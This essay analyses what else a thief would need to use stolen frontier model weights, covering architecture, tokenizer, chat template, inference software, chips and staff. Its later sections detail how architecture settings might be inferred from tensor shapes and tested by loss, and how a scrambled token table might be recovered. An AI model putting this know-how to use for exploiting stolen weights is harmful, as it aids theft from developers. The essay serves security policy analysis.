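# What a thief needs besides the weights to use a stolen frontier model

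## What a weight file contains and what surrounds it when a model runs

A large language model produces text by calculating, one short piece at a time, what should come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjusted during training. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as the parameters "that represent a model's knowledge". Developers save the weights as a file. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their leading models secret. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Such models are called open-weight.

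A thief who copies a closed model's weight file has the model's numbers. To get answers from them, the thief also needs a table that turns text into numbers, a message format, software, chips, and people who can make all this work together. Economists would call these complements, meaning things that people use together. The theft's value depends on how hard the complements are to replace, and informed people disagree about that.

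A weight file stores its weights in named blocks called tensors. One tensor might be a table of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or about 59 million weights, which take up 117 megabytes at the common size of two bytes each. A large model has hundreds or thousands of tensors. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, put the storage for frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time) in the terabytes. One terabyte holds 500 billion weights at two bytes each. The file normally gives each tensor's name and dimensions. It may not give the architecture, which is the sequence of calculations that uses the tensors, and it ordinarily contains no software to run those calculations.

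### One request, from typed text to answer

When a user types "How many days did February have in 1900?", the chat application puts a system prompt before the question. This contains the developer's written instructions about tone, rules, today's date and the available tools. The application then formats everything with the chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that shows where the instructions end, where the user's words begin and where the answer should start. During post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, the model was trained on a huge number of conversations in exactly this pattern. Given a different pattern, it may continue the user's question instead of answering it, or never stop writing.

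Next, the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed table. Three English words make about four tokens, so the question becomes about ten numbers. The numbering is arbitrary, and the developer settled it before training. With the wrong table, the model receives gibberish, and its output is also decoded into gibberish.

Only now do the weights come in. Each token number picks out one row of a tensor, a list of, say, 4,096 numbers that stands for the token. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main parts. The part called attention brings in information from the earlier text. It multiplies each token's list by three weight tensors to get a query, a key and a value, compares the current token's query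 with the keys of all the tokens so far, and adds up their values in proportion to the match:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $q$ is the query, $K$ and $V$ are the collected keys and values, $d$ is the length of the query, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. This lets the calculation at the end of the question draw on both "February" and "1900".

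The layer's other part works on each token separately. A tensor of 4,096 by 14,336 weights expands the token's list from 4,096 numbers to 14,336. A fixed rule, the activation function, then changes those numbers, for instance by setting negative ones to zero, and another tensor shrinks the list back to 4,096. In a mixture of experts, the layer holds many such sets of tensors and sends each token through only a few. The activation function usually has no learned numbers, so the file contains no tensor for it, and someone who has only the weights must find out some other way which function the model uses.

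After the last layer, one more tensor turns the final list into a score for every entry in the token table. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, using settings that the developer has tuned. It adds this token to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds. This process is called inference, and the program that runs it is the inference engine. The engine loads the tensors onto the chips, divides the work among them and serves many users' requests together. It also stores the keys and values of the text so far in the KV cache, so the chips don't have to recompute them every round. The chips need very fast memory, and none of the usual accelerators can hold a terabyte of weights alone, so a single copy of a model that size occupies several.

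In the February 1900 example, the process could end here with the answer 28. But the model might instead write a request to run a short calendar program. A model outputs only text, so other software, called the scaffolding, must recognise the request, run the program, add the result to the conversation and start inference again. The scaffolding does little in a chat, but in a coding job it may repeat this loop hundreds of times, keep notes and recover from errors.

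Openly released models and tools give an idea of how large each complement is and how easily an outsider could find a substitute.

| Complement | Rough size | Public equivalents | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (settings and model code) | A few kilobytes of settings; hundreds to thousands of lines of code | Yes for open-weight models; developers of closed models keep theirs secret | The tensors have no order of use, and nothing runs |
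| Tokenizer | Megabytes to tens of megabytes | Many, but each fits only its own family of models | Input and output are nonsense |
| Chat template | Kilobytes | Yes for open-weight models | Answers ramble or never end; tool requests break |
| System prompt | A paragraph to dozens of pages | Some developers publish theirs; anyone can write one | The model still answers, with worse habits and less context |
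| Inference engine | Up to hundreds of thousands of lines of code | Yes, including the free engines vLLM and SGLang | Nothing runs, or it runs slowly and at great cost |
| Chips | A server or two for one large copy; many thousands of chips for a mass service | On sale or for rent, within export controls | No output, or too little for many users |
| Scaffolding | Hundreds of lines to a large product | Yes, as open-source agent software | Questions get answers, but long tasks stall |
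| Skilled staff | A few people to several hundred | Much of the knowledge is public; experience is not | Faults go unexplained, and the model stays as it was |

### Four levels of use

Getting a sensible reply from a stolen model is much easier than competing with the company that trained it. A thief might have several goals between these two, and each depends on different rows of the table.

The lowest level of use is getting the model to run at all, which requires the architecture, the right tokenizer, an inference engine and enough chips for one copy. It may be slow and a little worse than the original, but that could be enough for one person with one harmful project.

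A more demanding level is to make the model perform as well on hard tasks for the thief as it does for its developer. This depends on the exact chat template, the settings, the arithmetic precision and good scaffolding. Failure at this level is hard to see. point.free's *Open weights are not open source*, a blogger's complaint about published models, describes the usual experience: the user downloads the weights, gets slow or incoherent output, and cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model, the compressed copy, the engine or the configuration. This is one frustrated user's account, but he had everything the developer chose to release, and a thief may have less.

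Running the model at scale, for a large company's customers or a whole government, mainly requires chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, gave an example in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from about the end of 2024. He said a country short of chips might deploy a model to one million users instead of ten million. Reasoning models make the shortage worse because they write out long intermediate work before they answer. Heim pointed out that a reply that takes ten seconds instead of one ties up the chips for all of that time.

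The most demanding level is to adapt the model and build its successor. A thief who wants to stay at the frontier needs training code, data, research staff and chips for experiments, none of which are in the weight file. A thief does not have to go through the levels in this order. An intelligence service, for example, might adapt a model to one narrow job without ever serving it to more than a few dozen analysts.

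### Whether the missing parts are small

RAND's 2024 report makes the fullest case for treating the weights as the chief asset. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, wrote it with five colleagues after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They argue that the weights combine every expensive ingredient of a model. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, thousands of chip-years of computing, a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data, and algorithmic improvements. Reproducing the weights means paying for all of that, but according to RAND, a thief faces "only two prerequisites": computing power for inference and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

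The weights are also the part that a company has the best chance of guarding. A file of several terabytes is easier to monitor, and most staff who use it never need to read it in full. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many employees have to know it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers.

In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said that a thief needs some understanding of machine learning and cannot always fully infer the architecture from the weights, but he called these "fairly small potatoes relative to being able to produce the weights yourself". He added that the developer cannot monitor a copy that runs elsewhere, and that others can train away the model's refusals.

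The cost comparison seems sound. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (It converted this to $0.0065 per word, but must have meant per thousand words.) At half a cent, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would buy 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. A thief with a half-empty server would pay more per token than a busy provider does, and reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. Even so, a single abuser would never come near the cost of training, though inference for a national economy is a large expense.

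Nevo's position is weaker on the architecture. On a forum page titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter guessed that rebuilding an unpublished model from a bare list of named tensors could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas its designers had used. No experiment supports this estimate, and its wide range mostly reflects how little is known. The commenter did cite one real case, in which outsiders needed a fair amount of work to run Google's open-weight model Gemma properly, even though they had a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. The best defence of Nevo's position comes from the same discussion, and it is that anyone able to steal the weights can very likely steal part of the code too. The person who asked the question concluded that when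 experts speak of stealing the weights, they mean the weights and whatever else the thief needs.

That shorthand is common in the public debate. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about their defences and every known attempt to access their weights. He warned that a theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Alper's Reuters report on the letters, published in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, describes weights as a model's exact parameters together with the code that makes it work. Having that code would largely remove the architecture problem, so a weight file alone is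 worth less to a thief.

Some security papers make claims as strong as Khanna's. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a chip's memory, says a competitor can serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost", which would end the original provider's advantage entirely. Yet the same passage explains that providers must spread inference over rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations. Serving the public from a stolen file is therefore expensive, even though copying the file costs almost nothing.

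*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. This is weak independent support for RAND's view, though, because Nevo is a senior author of both works and Dan Lahav, also an author of both, has a company, Irregular, that sells security services to AI laboratories. The paper discloses that interest.

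People who doubt that theft would close the gap between countries usually point to chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can gather enough computing power for individual high-priority projects, but that its smaller total limits how many frontier companies it can sustain and how widely they can deploy their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The forum post *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* predicts that China will steal the important early models anyway. It argues that the countries will then differ in computing power, in the time they need to adapt a stolen model and in how well they use it, with computing power mattering most. On this view, export controls have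 to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

Know-how is the less certain half of the doubters' case. Heim told ChinaTalk that stolen blueprints are not enough to make advanced chips, because technicians learn so much of the skill from one another through practice. He tentatively suggested that this kind of know-how might matter less in AI because the field is much younger. The obstacle could also shrink because, according to the forum post, a stolen model can help its new owners adapt it.

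Nevo and the doubters are mostly talking about different levels of use. Nevo worries most that someone will use a model to do something terrible, which requires only that the stolen copy runs and still has the dangerous ability. Khanna's letters concern a national lead, which also depends on how many people and firms can use the model and on who trains the next one. A theft could immediately erase the difference between two countries' best models but leave most of the difference in chips.

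OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases in which Chinese companies trained their own systems on the outputs of American models, Alper notes, but few cases are known in which anyone stole the weights themselves. What outsiders can do with a weight file therefore mostly has to be inferred from a handful of leaks and from models that developers released on purpose. Those releases tend to make a thief's prospects look better than they are, because a developer who publishes weights normally includes the tokenizer, the chat template and the architecture settings in the same download.

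## How much of the architecture can be read from the weights

Of the things a thief needs besides the weights, the architecture leaves the clearest traces in the weight file. How much a thief can read from those traces depends first on the file format.

Hugging Face's *safetensors* documents a file format that many open-weight developers use. Each file starts with a header that lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and place in the file, and the numbers fill the rest. Developers can also add free text to the header. Safetensors files hold no code, so they are safe to open. Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing models, created the format to replace pickle, whose files can run arbitrary code on the machine that opens them.

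GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, holds much more than the weights. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires each file to give the name of the model's architecture and the settings listed for that architecture, and has fields for the tokenizer and the chat template. But the program that opens the file must already contain the calculation for that architecture, because the specification treats storing the calculation in the file as a future extension.

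The same project's earlier formats did not name the architecture. To run Llama 2 70B from such a file, users had to type in how its attention heads were grouped, according to the instructions in Hugging Face's *Llama 2 70B*. Converting the file to GGUF also required a small constant used in normalization, and a reply in the forum thread *How to run LLAMA 2 70B model using llama.cpp* warns that a wrong value would harm the output. Users could have worked out the grouping from the tensor shapes, but not the constant.

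A company that writes both its weight files and the software that reads them does not need to describe the architecture in the files. The hard case for a thief is therefore a file that contains only the weights and the name and shape of each tensor.

### What the shapes of Llama 3 8B give away

Meta's Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, is a convenient test because Meta published its configuration. This table lists values from the copy on Hugging Face, and the last column shows how well someone with only the tensors could recover each one.

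| Fact | Value | With names and shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| Number type | 16-bit (bfloat16) | Read directly |
| Layers | 32 | Read directly, by counting the numbered names |
| Width (numbers per token) | 4,096 | Inferred from shapes |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 tokens | Inferred from shapes |
| Inner width of a layer's second part | 14,336 | Inferred from shapes |
| Query heads per key-value head | 4 | Inferred from shapes |
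| Size of one head | 128 | Absent; several sizes fit |
| Constant for encoding position | 500,000 | Absent |
| Activation function | SiLU | Absent |
| Constant in normalization | 0.00001 | Absent |

Most of the inferences are simple. For example, the embedding tensor, which turns each token number into a list of numbers, measures 128,256 by 4,096, so the model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096.

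Attention splits each token's query and key into shorter lists, called heads, and compares these separately. In Llama 3 8B, the query tensor produces 4,096 numbers per token and the key tensor only 1,024. Query and key heads must be the same length to be compared, so four query heads share each key head. But the shapes don't determine that length, since they fit 32 query heads of 128 numbers, 64 of 64 or 16 of 256. Meta chose 128, a common size, so an experienced guesser would try it first. But Google's Gemma used 256, as Unsloth, a small company that makes software for adapting open models, pointed out.

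The constant for encoding position belongs to a rule called RoPE (rotary position embedding). Attention on its own ignores word order. RoPE takes the numbers in each query and key head two at a time, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns it through an angle that grows with the token's position in the text:

$$\text{angle} = m \cdot b^{-2i/d}$$

Here $m$ is the position, $i$ the number of the pair (starting from zero), $d$ the size of the head and $b$ the constant, 500,000. Training doesn't change this rule, so the file has no tensor for it. Normalization, which keeps the lists of numbers at a steady scale, has a tensor of learned multipliers. But it first divides each list by $\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2)+\varepsilon}$, and the file doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, a small constant that prevents division by zero. The activation function is missing too. Each layer has two expanding tensors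 of 14,336 by 4,096 where an older design would have one. A specialist would recognise this as a gated layer, which multiplies two results together, but several functions could serve as the gate.

The position encoding a model needs can't be fully worked out from its tensor shapes, as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B show. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3-8B Files* and *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files* list weight files of the same sizes, about 15 gigabytes in total for each model, but the settings file is 654 bytes for Llama 3 and 779 for Llama 3.1. A Llama 3.1-type configuration on Hugging Face has the same tensor dimensions as Llama 3 8B but adds a rule that stretches the position encoding by a factor of eight, for texts of up to 131,072 tokens instead of 8,192.

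The weights reveal less of the architecture when the model is a mixture of experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has a small tensor, the router, that scores the experts for every token. The router's shape gives the number of experts, but not how many each token uses. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of notes on Meta's 2025 models, explains that Llama 4 Maverick sends each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others, and that layers with experts alternate with ordinary ones. The tensor names would reveal the alternation, but the shapes would be the same if each token used two, four or eight of the 128. A thief would also need the rule for combining the experts' results. The source code of llama.cpp, a free inference engine, has separate settings for the number of experts used and the scale of their outputs, as a copy on Hugging Face shows. Outsiders faced some of these questions when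 the French company Mistral first released its Mixtral model without code.

### How a thief would know that a guess is right

Ordinary text provides the test. Anyone can run the model on a page of prose and see how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The usual measure is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Guessing at random among 128,256 tokens gives a loss of 11.8. In tests by ikawrakow (2023), a llama.cpp developer, Llama 2 13B reached a perplexity of about 5.1, which is a loss of 1.6 (perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss). The weights were trained for a particular calculation, and a very different one would be very unlikely to predict English well by luck. A low loss is therefore strong evidence that most of the guesses about the architecture are right. The test requires the correct tokenizer.

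How many trials a thief needs depends on whether the unknowns can be tested one at a time. Suppose there are ten, with three options each. If each correct choice lowers the loss even while the other nine are wrong, the thief needs at most 30 trials. If the loss stays near 11.8 until all ten are right, the thief may have to try all $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations. If the unknowns form five pairs, and each pair lowers the loss only when both its choices are right, the thief needs at most 45 trials.

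At a minute per trial, even 59,049 trials take 41 days on one server, or less than a day on fifty. Twenty inseparable unknowns would make 3.5 billion combinations, which would take one server more than 6,600 years. In practice, some unknowns can probably be solved separately and others can't. The constant in normalization can be adjusted gradually on its own, while the size of a head and the pairing of its numbers in RoPE may have to be right together before attention works at all. All of this assumes that the correct option is on the thief's list, because trials can't find an operation that nobody has thought of.

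The test also becomes less sensitive as the thief's guesses get close to the correct values. On GitHub, xx205 reported in *Performance deterioration of LLaMA-2 model due to hardcoded rms_norm_eps* that llama.cpp used a normalization constant of 0.000001 for every model, while Llama 2 needed 0.00001. With the wrong constant, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 only matched the older LLaMA-1 7B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. But ikawrakow later measured a slightly better perplexity with a constant of 0.000005, which was also wrong, than after llama.cpp began taking the constant from the model file (5.1000 versus 5.1195). A thief who chose the value with the lowest loss would have kept the wrong one, probably with little harm to the model's performance.

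Larger omissions can go unnoticed in the same way. Google's Gemma 2 uses soft-capping, a fixed formula that limits the size of attention scores. According to Unsloth, leaving it out of attention affects the loss only somewhat in the 9B version, but the 27B version needs it. It's also hard to know what loss to aim for. Perplexity values from llama.cpp are not directly comparable with those from other projects, according to its documentation, because they depend strongly on implementation details. For a closed model, a thief could aim for the developer's published exam scores, but these also depend on prompts and tools.

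### Faults made by people who had the specification

Google released Gemma in February 2024 with a technical report and working code. Within weeks, *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Han and Han, 2024) listed eight problems in the report and in public versions of the software. Daniel and Michael Han, who run Unsloth, had spent about a week on them.

Two of the eight errors concerned the special tokens around a message, including a typo in Google's report. The others were in the arithmetic. For example, Gemma multiplies each token's list of numbers by the square root of the width, 3,072. That is 55.4256, but the 16-bit format Gemma uses rounds it to 55.5, and the model had been trained with the rounded number. Some versions used the exact form of the activation function where Gemma needed an approximation. Others stored token positions in the 16-bit format, which near 8,000 can represent only every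 32nd whole number. Positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192, so the model lost the order of neighbouring words.

Gemma still produced text despite these faults. A post in the thread *Dont download, google scuttled this model* reports that they were found by comparing five implementations, and that correcting them reduced one measure of the error from 10,000 to 100, mostly on long texts. Someone who stole a closed model would have no second implementation to compare unless they also took the developer's code.

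DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made a similar mistake in the demonstration code it released with its own model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, on 29 September 2025. The model has a new component, the indexer, that selects which earlier tokens attention should read. The indexer and the main attention both use RoPE, but they pair the numbers differently. The main attention pairs neighbours, the first number with the second and the third with the fourth, while the indexer pairs numbers from the first half of the list with numbers from the second half. The demonstration code paired neighbours in both places. On 17 November, DeepSeek announced that it had corrected the discrepancy, which could have degraded the model's performance.

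Baidu deployed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on its cloud service in October and measured its loss in performance. Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance and How a Simple RoPE Fix Restored It* gives the results beside those of the previous model, V3.1-Terminus.

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp with the fault | V3.2-Exp corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Verified (repairing real software) | 59.2 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
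| Finding a fact in a text of 128,000 tokens | 81.25% | 12.5% | 100% |

The correction took about a dozen lines of code and left the weights unchanged. Baidu's engineers had first tried two inference engines and various settings, but neither helped. They suspected a fault only because they could compare their results with the older model's scores and DeepSeek's own report.

More ordinary tests did not show the problem. SGLang, a widely used inference engine, had the same fault, according to *Change indexer weights_proj to fp32* (hlu1, 2025), a code change that also corrected the precision of one of the indexer's calculations. Before the correction, SGLang's guide, *DeepSeek V3.2 Usage*, reported 95.6% on school mathematics problems, as its developers expected, and 79.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against DeepSeek's official 79.9%. This is partly because the indexer has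 nothing to leave out when a text is short, so a bad choice does no harm. A thief who checked a stolen model on a few pages of prose and a standard exam could easily miss a fault like this and end up with a much worse coding agent.

Such faults can also return. In March 2026, *Fix ds indexer accuracy problem caused by k rope* (rjg-lyh, 2026) repaired the same RoPE mistake in software from the vLLM project. An earlier contributor had corrected it there, but a later change accidentally removed the correction. Google's newer Gemma 4 also had early problems. Its two smallest versions produced gibberish in public software when users switched off the KV cache, according to the release notes for Unsloth's *v0.1.36 beta*.

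### Which recent designs would be hard to guess

The indexer is a good example of a novelty that a thief would notice but might not understand. It gives every earlier token a score, and the main attention then reads only the highest-scoring ones. 52nlp's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp技术报告英中对照版* (2025), a bilingual copy of DeepSeek's report, contains the formula:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right)$$

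The score of earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$ is a weighted sum over the indexer's heads $j$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and DeepSeek chose it for speed. The file contains the tensors that produce $q$, $k$ and $w$, so a specialist would see a small extra attention mechanism in every layer and might well guess its purpose. The tensors' shapes don't reveal the ReLU, the number of tokens to keep or the pairing that DeepSeek got wrong in its own demonstration.

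According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the reference code also applies a fixed rotation, a Hadamard transform, and works in 8-bit numbers. The rotation would matter less than the other hidden parts. Rotating both the query and the key leaves their product unchanged, so a thief who used more precise numbers could omit the rotation and get nearly the same scores. Running the model as efficiently as DeepSeek does is harder. The vLLM team (2025) had DeepSeek's code and still called the compressed storage of keys "new and different" and non-trivial to support.

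Design choices that have no tensor of their own are harder for a thief to discover. Llama 4 has layers without position encoding at regular intervals, and a fixed chunk size for attention. Both appear as plain settings in *Mirror llama4 rope scaling fixes, small model simplify*, a change to Meta's Llama Stack software. Llama 4 Scout also adjusts its attention scores during inference to handle long texts better, according to *The Llama 4 Herd*. A thief with only the tensors might never suspect this, because the adjustment helps only on long inputs. Meta changed Scout's position settings after the release, and Unsloth helped get the new ones working in llama.cpp.

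Gemma 4's weights would reveal more in one respect, because its number of key-value heads can vary by layer, according to a comment in the code of llama-rs, another program for running models. For example, there may be eight in layers that attend only to nearby text and one in layers that attend to all of it. The tensor shapes would show this pattern, but not how much text counts as nearby.

Soon after a new design is published, it is no longer hard to guess. SGLang now provides settings for running GLM-5, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, with the same kind of indexer as DeepSeek's. A thief who found similar tensors in a stolen American model would try DeepSeek's formula first. Ideas that a closed developer has kept secret are harder to guess, and outsiders don't know how many there are.

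### Months, or millions of years

The high end of the forum estimate for rebuilding an unpublished model, millions of person-years, is hard to believe. A company with 5,000 employees would need 200 years to put in even one million person-years, so the figure exceeds the entire effort of any AI developer. A thief can also test a guess in minutes using the trained weights, while the inventors had to train a model to find out whether a new idea worked.

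The low end of the estimate, many person-months, looks too high for a conventional model. The weights leave out only a handful of facts, most of which have a few usual values, and a skilled engineer could probably get the model to run well within days or weeks. Another participant in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggested trying the standard activation functions in turn, but thought a frontier model had too many tensors for brute force to recover the whole design. The number of tensors overstates the difficulty, because layers repeat. Llama 3 8B has 291 tensors, but each of its 32 layers contains the same nine kinds.

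A reasonable guess is that working out the architecture of a frontier model with several unpublished ideas would take many person-months, and some of the quality might never be recovered. The same participant said that language models are "weirdly resilient" and might still work with the wrong activation function. That helps a thief who wants any useful output, but it makes the original's full ability harder to recover, because mistakes are harder to notice when the model still works. The person who started the discussion had asked whether thieves would end up with an "inferior bizarro model", which is a fair description of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in October 2025.

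Whether the thief also gets the code matters more than any of these estimates. The forum's reply that a thief would probably take the code too seems right for most kinds of theft. A server that runs the model for users must have both the weights and the instructions for using them, so an intruder there can find both. Size is not an obstacle, because Llama 3 8B's settings file is more than 20 million times smaller than its weights.

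The exceptions are thefts from places that hold only weights, such as a backup or a storage system separate from the code, and models whose developer has concealed the architecture. Even then, a former employee or a later publication might supply the missing details. A thief who gets the code still has to run it correctly, which took DeepSeek seven weeks with its own model.

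## Recovering the tokenizer and the chat format

A thief needs the right tokenizer to test a guess about the architecture on ordinary prose, and a plain weight file doesn't contain one. The tokenizer converts text to and from the numbers that the model takes in and gives out.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Nearly all current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method borrowed from data compression. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Software splits a large sample of text into words, and the words into bytes, which have 256 possible values. It counts how often each adjacent pair occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. In the text "the then the that", t and h occur together four times, so "th" becomes the first new token. An e follows "th" three times, so "the" becomes the second. After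 100,000 steps or more, common words have their own tokens and rare words consist of several. The ordered record of the joins is called the merge list. To tokenize new text, software splits it into bytes and repeats the joins in the same order.

Developers usually number the 256 bytes first and then each new token as it is added, so "th" would be number 256 and "the" number 257. Any other numbering would work equally well if the rows of the model's embedding tensor were in the matching order. The file contains each row's values but not the text the row represents.

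*AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the effect of a wrong table. Kim and Kang swapped the ordinary tokens of Llama 3 8B for one another and gave the model test questions in this form. Its MMLU score fell from 67.3% to 25.2%, about what guessing achieves with four options, and its school mathematics score fell from 75.9% to 1.2%. They had tried to swap tokens for others of similar meaning, so a random table would hardly do better.

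The table of token numbers matters far more than exactly how the text is split. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) gave models correctly numbered tokens but split the words at random places. Across 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. A thief who had identified only the single-character tokens could therefore send the model readable questions, although it would still answer in ordinary tokens. The title of *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) indicates that this tolerance varies by language.

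The merge list also matters less than it seems to. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, discarded the list for the open-weight model Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and took the longest matching token each time, from left to right, which reduced performance very little. Applying the joins in a random order did more damage, but mostly to long texts. The MMLU score fell from 65.6% to 61.7%, while a measure of how closely the model's free writing resembles human writing fell from 0.904 to 0.245, so here too a standard exam would not have revealed most of the damage.

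### A cipher with 128,256 symbols

If a thief knew every entry in Llama 3's vocabulary but not the numbering, recovering the token table would be like solving a substitution cipher with 128,256 symbols. There are 128,256! possible tables, a number with nearly 600,000 digits, but a large number of possible keys doesn't make such a cipher unbreakable. A substitution cipher on the English alphabet has 26! keys, about $4 \times 10^{26}$, and people solve those by hand because the disguised letters are still as frequent as the originals and still have the same neighbours.

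Token frequency is the classic starting point, and the weights contain some information about it. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports that the output tensor, which scores every token at the end of the calculation, encodes each token's probability along one common direction. The length of a token's row is a poorer guide to its frequency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that early in the training of OLMo-1B, a small open model, output rows get longer as frequency rises but shorter again for the most common tokens, while input rows all have nearly the same length.

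A frequency ranking identifies only a few tokens, however. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the token of rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. Neighbours in the ranking differ in frequency by about 10% at rank 10, but by only 0.01% at rank 10,000, which is far less than the difference between one collection of text and another. Kim and Kang recovered under 0.01% of their swapped tokens by matching frequencies. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar attack on a scheme that hides users' text from a cloud provider. The correct token was among the attacker's best 100 candidates 1% of the time when the reference was general public text, and 16.5% of the time when the reference came from the same medical dataset as the hidden text.

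The numbering gives a second clue if the developer kept the usual order. Low numbers then belong to bytes and to pairs that were common early in the process. A thief could train a new tokenizer on similar text and compare the two, but the match would be loose, because the order of the joins depends heavily on the mix of training text. Hayase and colleagues used this very sensitivity to work out the mix from a known tokenizer. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of category $i$ (English, say, or Python code) and $c_{i,p}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in that category after the earlier joins, then the pair $m$ that the tokenizer joined next must satisfy

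$$\sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,m} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

Thousands of such inequalities narrowly limit the possible share of each type of text in the training data. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, merged a semicolon with a line break at step 52, which suggests that it was trained on a lot of computer code. The method estimated that 39% of the tokenizer's training text was not in English. Unusual tokens can also reveal a particular source, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), because some would be unlikely to enter the vocabulary without it. A tokenizer is therefore useful to a competitor even without the weights.

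### Matching one model's tokens to another's

The most promising clue is the geometry of the embedding tensor. Models place related tokens near one another, so the rows for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close in any good model. The coordinates differ between models, but the pattern of distances may not. If $D_A$ lists the distances between all rows of the stolen model and $D_B$ those of an open model with the same vocabulary, the task is to find the reordering $P$ that makes the two agree best:

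$$\min_P \left\lVert D_A - P D_B P^{\top} \right\rVert$$

This works only if the patterns are similar across models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,000 tokens across models of different sizes from the same family and usually found a strong correlation. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output tensors, only the output tensors matched well. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compared different families and found similar geometry for the tokens they shared, except in the multilingual model BLOOM. In both studies, the researchers knew which row stood for which token.

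*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that needs no such dictionary. It works on embeddings of whole passages, each represented by a single list of numbers, and trains a translator between two models' embeddings using different texts for each model. The training rewards translations that resemble the target model's real embeddings, return to their starting point when translated back, and preserve the distances between texts. In each of 20 pairings of five text models, between 82% and 100% of translations were closer to the right embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Direct matching methods scored about zero whenever the two models were built on different base networks, even though those methods were given the candidate answers.

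This is encouraging for a thief, but the conditions were favourable. Jha and colleagues normally trained on a million passages per model. In one pairing, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they used only 50,000 passages from one of the models, and to 1% when they used 10,000. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. On medical records, some pairings got only 1% right. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is large enough by this standard, but many of its rows are barely trained and so have no reliable neighbours. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) notes that BPE vocabularies have long tails of tokens about which a model has learned little.

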